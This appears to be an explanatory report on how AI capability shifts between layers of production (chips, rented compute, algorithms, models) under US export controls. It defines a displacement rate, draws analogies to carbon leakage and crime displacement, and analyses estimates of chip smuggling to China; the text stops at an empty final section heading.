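# How AI capability shifts to whichever layer of production is left unrestricted

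## Which layers make up AI production, and who can restrict each?

Making an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT or Claude starts with the machines that print computer chips. Data centres house the chips, which developers use to train a model that people reach over the internet. Training also requires data and algorithms, the methods and program designs that turn data into a working model. These inputs make up the AI stack, and each is a layer where a government or company can restrict access.

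The United States has repeatedly restricted access to layers of AI production since October 2022, mainly to hold back AI development in China. Companies that lost access to one layer have tried to make up for it with others, for instance by renting chips they could no longer buy. Whether that works depends a good deal on who controls each layer and how easily they can deny access.

### From lithography machine to user

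The production of a large language model, an AI that reads and writes text, starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that sells machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. These machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, uses them to make the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. Other companies design the chips, chiefly Nvidia in California, which held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry, Heim and colleagues mapped the supply chain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

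A processor this fast would be idle much of the time if it used ordinary memory. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The finished chips go into data centres by the thousand. In 2023 Amazon announced a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100s, then the standard AI chip. Sastry and colleagues estimate that it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few AI developers own a computer that large. Outside China, most rent chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google and send their work to the data centre over a network. Using chips this way, without owning or importing them, is called remote access.

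Training turns all that computing power, together with data, into a model. The model is a neural network, and a neural network is in essence a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training the computer gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then it does the same again, across trillions of words. Engineers measure the effort in floating-point operations (FLOP), single sums or multiplications, and the total for a training run is a simple product:

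FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of training

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If a large run achieves 40 per cent of that, Amazon's 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. Two American rules have set a threshold at that total. The computation used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010, which is fast enough to overtake most such thresholds.

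Export law rates a single chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. To compare mixed stocks of chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

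A training run produces a file of weights. Running the model to answer a request is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but requests keep coming, and in total they use more chips than training does. Amazon once estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A country that is short of chips therefore has trouble both building a model and serving one to its population.

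Most users never handle a model's weights directly. The developer keeps them on servers it owns or rents and lets customers send questions and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The answers are a separate layer because a competitor can collect them and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Some developers release the weights themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses "open-weight" to describe a model whose trained weights third parties can download, run and adapt. Once third parties have downloaded the weights, they no longer need the developer.

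### What makes a layer easy or hard to restrict

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs and the finished model on four properties. Detectability is how easily an outsider can notice that someone has or uses the thing. Excludability is how well its holder can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how well anyone can measure the amount. The last property is supply chain concentration: the fewer the suppliers, the fewer the companies a government has to regulate. Their ratings come out like this:

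| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Computing power scores high throughout because it is physical. A large data centre covers several football fields, needs permits and a power connection, and shows up on satellite images, although a determined owner could put one underground. Chips have specifications that anyone can add up. They are also rivalrous, meaning that while one company's program occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity.

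The table's single row for computing power covers three layers with different holders. Lithography machines are the easiest to control because one company sells the advanced ones. Chips are smaller and far more numerous, and their maker has little control over where they go after they leave the factory. Rented computing power never crosses a border. The provider can disconnect a customer in seconds, which makes it very excludable, but a regulator who knows where the data centre is still does not know who is using the machines or for what. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chip controls presuppose that someone can check how buyers use the chips after the sale, catch diversion through third countries and stop the same buyers from renting equivalent power, but that the controls themselves supply none of those abilities. "High" in the table is best read as a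 judgement about what a well-equipped authority could do.

Algorithms and data are hard to restrict once they are published. A company can keep a training method secret, and leading companies publish much less than they did before 2020. But anyone can copy a published paper at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Patents and contracts help somewhat, though less across borders. Sastry and colleagues also list talent as a secondary input. A free country has only blunt and limited means, such as visas, of controlling where people take their skills.

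The trained model's "medium" excludability looks like an average of two extremes. A hosted model is about as excludable as anything in the stack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company, which makes the Claude models, received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic announced the same day that it was withdrawing both models from everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the company had no quick way to tell foreign customers from American ones.

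No authority can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled its weights for public release. At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. People still need hardware to run the model, perhaps a few dozen data-centre chips for one copy of a frontier model, and hardware is the only layer that nobody can copy.

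### Who has the power to restrict

Governments mostly use export controls, laws that require a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or people. The item can be a machine, software or technical knowledge, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner at home can also count as an export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the relevant rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item that a foreign factory makes with American technology can need an American licence, which is how the United States can control the sale of a chip from Taiwan to a buyer in Shanghai.

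Other governments can also restrict layers. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, and China answered the chip controls with its own controls on raw materials that chipmakers need. Private companies can restrict access without any law by refusing a customer or closing an account.

Computing power is concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI, a research group whose data Gomes reproduces, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in 2025 and China had some 15 per cent. The rental market is more spread out. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), also cited by Gomes, counted 49 cloud regions (clusters of data centres that a provider offers to the public) with AI-capable processors in those two countries and 52 in the rest of the world. A region can be small, so the count is a poor measure of capacity, but it does mean that many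 governments have machines on their territory that someone in a restricted country might want to rent.

American restrictions since 2022 have targeted first hardware, then models, and then rented hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law-firm briefing, calls this expansion progressive, "albeit in fits and starts".

| Date | Step | Layer |
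|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of leading AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Equipment, chips |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and makes the chip licence follow a buyer's headquarters | Equipment, chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends chip licences worldwide and covers the weights of the largest closed models | Chips, weights |
| May 2025 | BIS abandons the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply | Chips, weights |
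| June 2026 | The Commerce Department suspends foreign access to two Anthropic models, then lifts the order on 30 June | Hosted models |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Rented computing power |

Under the 2023 headquarters test, a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) shows that this test outlasted the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule applies the same test to tenants. The January 2025 weights control covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and BIS never enforced it.

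### Keeping a lead, or keeping something out of reach

A restriction can have a relative aim, which is to stay ahead of a particular rival, or an absolute aim, which is to prevent anyone from gaining a dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon. People who argue about whether the controls "work" often have different aims in mind. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the absolute kind because it regulates listed chemicals and their precursors based on what they can do, whichever member state holds them.

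American AI controls have been mostly relative in form, but their justifications mix relative and absolute aims. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the purpose is to ensure that the United States will "maintain global AI dominance", which is a relative aim. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, warns of AI that helps to build weapons of mass destruction or run cyber-espionage campaigns. Those harms would matter whoever caused them, but the rule limits renting only by companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

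The June 2026 order shows why the difference matters. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that exposed the model's skill at finding software flaws. The company objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little for an absolute aim, because the same skill was still available in other models.

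Suppose the leading company reaches some capability in January, and a chip restriction delays its rival from April to December. The restriction has lengthened the lead from three months to eleven, and it can do so again with each new generation of models. But if the aim is to keep the capability out of reach, the restriction has delayed failure by eight months at most. If anyone publishes an equally capable open-weight model in June, that absolute aim fails in June, however well the chip controls work.

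## What does it mean for capability to move between layers?

A developer that can no longer buy advanced chips might rent them abroad, write programs that need fewer of them, or train its model on a competitor's answers. Capability that it regains this way is displacement, provided that the restriction caused the move and the developer would not have made it otherwise. The displacement rate is the share of the lost capability that comes back:

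displacement rate = (actual capability − capability with the restriction and no response) ÷ (capability with no restriction − capability with the restriction and no response)

All three quantities refer to the same developer on the same date. An outsider can observe only the actual capability. The other two are counterfactuals, estimates of what would have happened under different conditions, so people who agree about every chip shipment can still disagree about them.

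### A developer that loses 80 units out of 100

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of computing power until a chip restriction cuts it to 20. It then obtains 15 units through smuggling and rents another 20 in data centres abroad, which brings it to 55. The developer has replaced 35 of the 80 units it lost, so the displacement rate is about 44 per cent.

The 44 per cent figure includes smuggling, which is evasion. The rule already bans smuggled chips, so better enforcement would stop them. A rule on chip sales doesn't cover renting, so a government that wants to stop renting has to write another rule, as BIS did in November 2026. Only the 20 rented units moved to another layer, and they make up 25 per cent of the loss. The 44 per cent figure is more useful for judging what the restriction achieved overall, and the 25 per cent figure for judging whether it needs to cover more layers.

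Now suppose that algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a training method yields for a given amount of computation, doubles for everyone. Physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute, and it develops like this:

| | Restricted developer | Unrestricted rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 100 | 100 |
| Restriction, no response | 20 | 100 |
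| After smuggling and rental | 55 | 100 |
| After efficiency doubles | 110 | 200 |

The developer now has 110 units of effective compute, more than before the restriction. With no restriction it would have 200, and with the restriction and no response it would have 40. The displacement rate is therefore (110 − 40)/(200 − 40), which is again 44 per cent. The doubling from ordinary progress cancels out because it multiplies every term in the formula by two. A before-and-after comparison would include that doubling and make the restriction appear to have failed.

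*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect lowers the investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so more developers can reach it. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the performance that any given investment can achieve, which is why the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead.

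In the example, the access effect takes the restricted developer past its old 100 units to 110, while the performance effect keeps it at 55 per cent of its rival's 200. The restriction therefore succeeds if the aim is to keep the rival ahead, but if the aim is to keep the developer below a fixed level of capability, it only delays failure. If a dangerous skill takes 105 effective units, the rival reaches it once efficiency has risen by 5 per cent, and the restricted developer reaches it once efficiency has risen by 91 per cent. Pilz and colleagues want the leading developers to use the time in between to test their models for dangerous skills and build defences.

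These results depend on some simplifying assumptions. Some tasks have a ceiling, and near it the relative aim fails as well, because the leader has almost nothing left to gain while everyone else catches up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. By contrast, if the leading companies keep their best methods secret, efficiency doesn't double for everyone, and the restricted developer ends up below 55 per cent.

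Ordinary progress is easy to subtract here because the example stipulates how much there was. It is harder to separate out in real trends. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the scientific papers behind Chinese patents and finds that the share produced in China rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025. The Chinese share overtook the American share in 2021, the year before the chip controls began. Patents are very different from AI capability, but anyone who credits the controls with making China self-reliant has to allow for a trend that was already two decades old.

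Chip purchases raise the same difficulty. According to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese buyers are switching to domestic versions of older chip types because they want insurance against future controls, their government is pushing them, and the domestic chips have become competitive. Switching for insurance counts as displacement, while switching because the domestic chips are competitive mostly doesn't. Switching under government pressure could be either, depending on whether officials would have applied that pressure without the controls.

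### A strong thesis and a weak one

The strong displacement thesis is that restricting a layer only moves capability to other layers, so the displacement rate is at or near 100 per cent. The weak thesis is that the restricted party regains some of what it lost, after a delay and by spending additional resources.

Climate policy offers a numerical example of the strong thesis. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) describes a hypothetical case in which the Netherlands puts its own carbon price on power generation and cuts domestic emissions by one tonne. If the Dutch then import electricity whose production adds one tonne elsewhere in Europe, the policy has not reduced total emissions.

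Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) come close to the strong thesis in *Whack-a-Chip*, which has a subtitle about the "futility" of hardware-centred controls. Their main case is the Chinese company Tencent, which powered its large model Hunyuan-Large with Nvidia H20s, less capable chips that American rules permitted at the time. The case shows that a restricted company can build a capable model. To support the strong thesis, it would also have to show how good a model Tencent would have built with unlimited H100s. The developer in the 100-unit example could also point to a better model than any it had trained before, despite losing 45 per cent of its computing power.

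The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* contains something closer to the weak thesis, despite its title. One commentator it quotes says that even with smuggling, chip controls "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development. The article adds that the controls sped up China's long-standing drive to make its own chips. These claims are compatible because the cost is immediate, while any self-sufficiency comes later.

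The weak thesis is easy to accept but not very informative, because it fits a displacement rate of 5 per cent as well as one of 90. The rate can also differ from skill to skill. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points to the Ukrainian army's use of small models, with millions of parameters, on hardware many times less powerful than Nvidia's data-centre chips. A rule on top-end chips never took that skill away, so nothing had to move. This is a gap in the rule's coverage, and a displacement rate can't be calculated for it because the denominator would be zero.

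Gomes is more concerned with where capability goes than with how much of it comes back. Users who lose a monitored service may turn to an unmonitored one, and Gomes expects more of them to remain where auditors can observe them if they have a supervised and subsidised alternative. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is decent evidence that employees get around bans, but it can't show how much use the bans moved elsewhere because it has no figure for use before the bans.

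### What displacement requires

Displacement requires a substitute that can do the restricted input's job. Rented chips are a close substitute for owned ones. Processors and high-bandwidth memory are complements because a chip needs both, so a developer short of memory gains little from more processors. The substitute must also cost less than the capability is worth to whoever wants it, and the developer needs the skill to use it and enough time to do so while the capability still matters.

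Encryption met all of these conditions. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the knowledge spread anyway through academic publications and open-source software, and that the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Anyone abroad could copy the software at almost no cost, and competent programmers could use it straight away.

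A developer that pays double for a hardware substitute, such as rented computing power, has less left for staff and data. Its displacement rate may look high if one counts only chips, even though its models are worse than that count suggests.

### Why substitution grows with time

In a passage that Gomes quotes, Sastry and colleagues expect restricted parties to turn first to smuggled chips, permitted chips and cloud rental, and in the medium term to find ways of using larger quantities of weaker chips. The quick routes rely on what already exists, while the slower ones take new engineering, which scarcity can give people a reason to do. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that a change in prices spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive", where a factor is an input to production.

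Something similar happened to British cotton mills during the American Civil War. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014) describes how the war and the Union blockade cut off supplies from the South, which had sent Britain about three-quarters of its raw cotton. Output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or went on short time. India was the only large alternative, but its cotton was of low quality and hard to clean. In the first year of the war, inventors made simple improvements to the cleaning and preparing machines. More advanced machines came later, and patents of this kind peaked three years into the war. Hanlon estimates that waste from Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 per cent between 1862 and 1868.

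Hanlon also has a comparison group, which is rare in this field. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the supplies were too small for inventors to design machines for them. Their prices relative to American cotton stayed low, while the relative price of Indian cotton fell and then recovered as the new machines arrived. The machines therefore seem to have caused the recovery, though they came too late to prevent the slump.

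More recently, in 2010, China limited exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) finds that prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. Outside China, inventors took out many more patents for using rare earths efficiently or doing without them, and industries that depended heavily on rare earths later increased their exports faster than other industries in the same country.

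Alfaro and colleagues then built a model of world trade. When the model holds technology fixed, countries outside China suffer considerable losses, but when firms can redirect their research, innovation makes up for almost all of the loss. This result comes from a model, and it concerns rare earths, which products often contain only in tiny quantities. Engineers may find computing power harder to design out, because it is one of the largest costs of a frontier AI model.

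The cotton inventors improved machines for the plentiful input, while the rare-earth inventors found ways to use less of the scarce one. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) accounts for both responses. High prices encourage research on scarce inputs, and large markets encourage research on abundant ones. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. Improving machines for Indian cotton was profitable because it was a fair replacement for American cotton, whereas rare earths have few good replacements, so it was profitable to use less of them. A Chinese developer short of Nvidia chips could respond either way, by helping to improve domestic chips or by writing algorithms that need less computation.

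Scarcity can also discourage invention. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2009) shows that a shortage of workers encourages technical advances if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, as when machines take over workers' tasks, and discourages them if it makes an extra worker more valuable. The same test applies to chips. When efficiency doubles in the 100-unit example, the restricted developer gains 55 effective units and its rival gains 100. If every unit is worth the same, the restricted developer benefits less from efficiency research than its rival. The two benefit equally if returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling is worth the same amount whatever the starting point. The restricted developer benefits more only if extra units lose value faster than that. It might still do more of this research because it can't spend the money on chips.

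If scarcity does prompt better algorithms, the extra gain counts as displacement. Suppose the restricted developer multiplies its efficiency by 2.2 while everyone else doubles theirs. It then has 121 effective units, and its displacement rate rises from 44 to 51 per cent. If the rival copies the method, the rival has 220 units and the developer again has 55 per cent as many as the rival. The displacement rate stays at 51 per cent because it compares the developer with what it would otherwise have been, not with the rival.

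### Carbon leakage

Climate economists measure a ratio much like the displacement rate. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act to cut emissions, divided by the fall inside them. Leakage can happen because production moves to places with weaker rules, or because the countries that act burn less fuel, which lowers its price and leads others to burn more.

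Estimates of leakage vary widely. One model that the IPCC reviews puts leakage from the Kyoto Protocol at 10.5 per cent. Another gives a range of 25 to 130 per cent, mainly because it treats products from different countries as interchangeable and uses different assumptions about how heavy industry competes. A rate above 100 per cent would mean the policy raises global emissions.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a mean leakage rate of 27 per cent across 25 modelling studies, with estimates from −8 to 90 per cent. The estimated rate drops by nearly five percentage points for every additional 10 per cent of world emissions that a scheme covers. This is some reason to expect that chip restrictions leak less when more supplier countries join.

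Data from existing schemes look rather different from the models. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on international trade in goods, but firms did steer new investment away from regulated regions. This fits with substitution taking time, since a company won't abandon a working steel mill but can build the next one elsewhere. The trade result may understate leakage, because most of the studies behind it cover years when the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits.

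The analogy fails on what counts as success, because AI capability has thresholds. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a policy with 27 per cent leakage still delivers 73 per cent of its intended cut. But if a dangerous model takes 50 units to train, and a restriction cuts a developer from 100 units to 20, the developer has to regain only 30 of the 80 it lost. A displacement rate of 38 per cent is then enough to defeat a policy meant to prevent the model altogether. Emissions are also a by-product that a steelmaker would happily do without, whereas an AI developer wants the capability itself.

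### Crime that moves, and benefits that spread

Criminology has its own version of the strong thesis, the common belief that if police guard one street, crime simply moves to the next. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations contained more than 570 checks for side effects. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, 26 per cent of these checks found displacement, and 27 per cent found that crime also fell among places or targets the measures did not cover.

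Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* says these benefits spread because offenders are unsure how far the new risk extends and come to think that a crime is no longer worth the effort. The June 2026 order to Anthropic had a slightly similar result, since American users lost access too.

The percentages give the share of checks whose results were "consistent with" displacement, but they don't measure how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could estimate that amount for only 13 studies. When crime did move to nearby places in those studies, less of it moved, on average, than the measures had prevented.

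The overall rates, 26 per cent for displacement and 27 per cent for spreading benefits, combine two different patterns. Almost half of the checks looked at nearby places, where benefits spread in 37 per cent of checks and crime moved in 23 per cent. The other 300 checks looked for changes in the target, method, timing or type of crime. Displacement appeared in 28 per cent of these and spreading benefits in only 17 per cent. This second, less encouraging set of figures is the closer match for AI, because a developer that stops buying chips and starts renting them is changing its method.

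The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three things that decide whether crime moves: motivation, familiarity with other targets and methods, and opportunity. If the local supermarket hires a guard, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one, but a career criminal may well look for another way to make money. For AI, the three factors correspond closely to what the capability is worth, whether people have the skill to use a substitute, and whether a substitute exists.

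Motive seems to have affected whether crime moved in Bogotá, where the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that most crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets, with property crime moving most readily. The study rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2 to 3 per cent, but it found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5 per cent. One interpretation is that people with a lasting motive go elsewhere, while people who act in the heat of the moment don't.

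AI developers have a motive about as lasting as anyone's, along with money and engineers. The low average displacement rate in crime research includes many casual offenders, so it probably understates how often a determined company would find another route. Bogotá had untreated streets for comparison, but American chip controls apply to all of China at once, so anyone estimating their displacement rate has to construct a comparison from a model or from earlier trends.

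## What happened when advanced chips were restricted?

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for AI chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia left the processing power of its A100 and H100 largely unchanged but slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes per second, creating the A800 and H800, which it could sell in China. A slow connection matters most in training, when thousands of chips constantly share results, and much less for jobs that fit on a few chips.

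BIS closed that route in October 2023 by no longer considering how fast a chip connects to other chips. Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and weaker chips could need one too if they had enough performance for their size. Nvidia designed the H20 around the new limits, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the rule would have covered it. An H100 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, but the H20 has faster memory, so it is better at inference than you would expect from its TPP.

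Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department required a licence for them in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts this at around 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about $82,000 each. In two large smuggling cases that Epoch lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each before any resale mark-up. The permitted H20s therefore cost more than three times as much per unit of processing power, though buyers were also paying for the memory.

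The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself. Beijing therefore caused part of the shortage after that date, and estimates of the effect of American controls should exclude that part.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which is roughly an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent cut for the US government. Under a January 2026 BIS rule, officials decide on licences case by case, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. By March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company had begun gearing up H200 production for China (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Licensed H200 sales aren't displacement, because they happen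 when the government loosens the restriction, not when buyers evade it.

### Buying through subsidiaries

Chinese companies also bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Since November 2023, such sales had required a licence under the headquarters test, which covers any buyer whose ultimate parent company is based in China. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed this test for the most powerful chips, so when BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, exporters wondered whether the test still applied to those chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did.

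Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* describes the earlier purchases as legal. But a BIS spokesperson quoted in Tolomia (2026) said the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023", which would mean unlicensed sales were violations all along. Although the guidance could stop new purchases, BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a law-firm briefing, takes this to include chips that arrived without a valid licence.

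The only public figure for these purchases comes from one unnamed source, who told the South China Morning Post that they probably totaled hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware says chips in its headline but servers in its text, and a server usually holds eight chips. The figure is therefore too uncertain to use for calculating a displacement rate. Estimates of smuggling also exclude these chips as long as they stay abroad.

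### Estimating the smuggled total

Epoch counts chips as smuggled only if they physically entered China in breach of American controls. It starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Many of these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer and faster than the H100, so the total is equivalent to about 282,000 H100s.

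Two cases account for 89 per cent of that total. The Department of Justice announced the larger one in March 2026 (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Epoch identifies the server maker as Supermicro and counts $2.5 billion worth of servers, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, that allegedly went to a pass-through company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers ended up in China, but it explicitly places only $510 million worth there.

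The other big case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch converts the missing 50,000 into 111,000 H100-equivalents. An inventory gap is weaker evidence than an indictment, and Epoch's model allows that none of these chips may have reached China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, has since reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. This makes it less likely that none of the missing chips reached China, but it hardly narrows the estimate of how many did.

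Epoch estimates total smuggling by discounting the traced cases for false or exaggerated allegations, then dividing the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light. That share is unknown. Epoch's median guess is 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. This half of the model has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the 282,000 traced remain after the discounts. From those 130,000, the total would be about 160,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, and 1.3 million if 10 per cent does.

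The other half of the model starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000.

Epoch then averages the two halves, giving more weight to the traced cases, to get 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An average of 530,000 and 700,000 that gives more weight to the lower figure should be below their midpoint of 615,000. The published median is higher because, as Epoch acknowledges, averaging random draws from two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two halves are independent,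 and five cases appear in both. Epoch calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, which looks too confident given that the range from its traced cases begins at 180,000.

By Epoch's figures, China had legally bought or produced roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then. If another 660,000 were smuggled, they made up about a third of the total. That share would be a fifth at the low end of the interval and well over half at the high end.

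The median also implies a good deal of undiscovered smuggling. Even if every traced chip reached China, another 380,000 H100-equivalents would have had to arrive undetected, which would take nearly three more operations as large as the alleged Supermicro one. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or roughly ten H100s each. It would take about 38,000 shipments of that size to make up the difference, so a few more large operations seem likelier. Investigators tend to find large operations eventually. If none turn up over the next few years, the true total was probably towards the lower end of Epoch's interval.

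Earlier estimates were lower but similar in size. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch's median for the same year is 169,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, projected 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weak support because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its market model from CNAS.

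### A check against customs records

Customs data offer a way to test for smuggling without relying on journalists or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch, September 2026) compares the server trade that China and Malaysia each recorded for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because a smuggler has to deceive officials in Malaysia, where the shipment needs a permit, but has less reason to lie to Chinese customs.

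The missing $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the manufacturer's prices in Epoch's cases, or fewer if importers declared a marked-up price. This range is below Epoch's lower bound of 290,000, but it covers only one route.

Two countries' trade records rarely match, even when traders report honestly. Chinese customs records imports by country of origin, so a server assembled in Malaysia and resold through Hong Kong can appear in Chinese records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysian records as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have held no restricted chips. The comparison makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more believable, but it is too imprecise to show whether the national total was 300,000 or a million.

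### Enforcement since 2025

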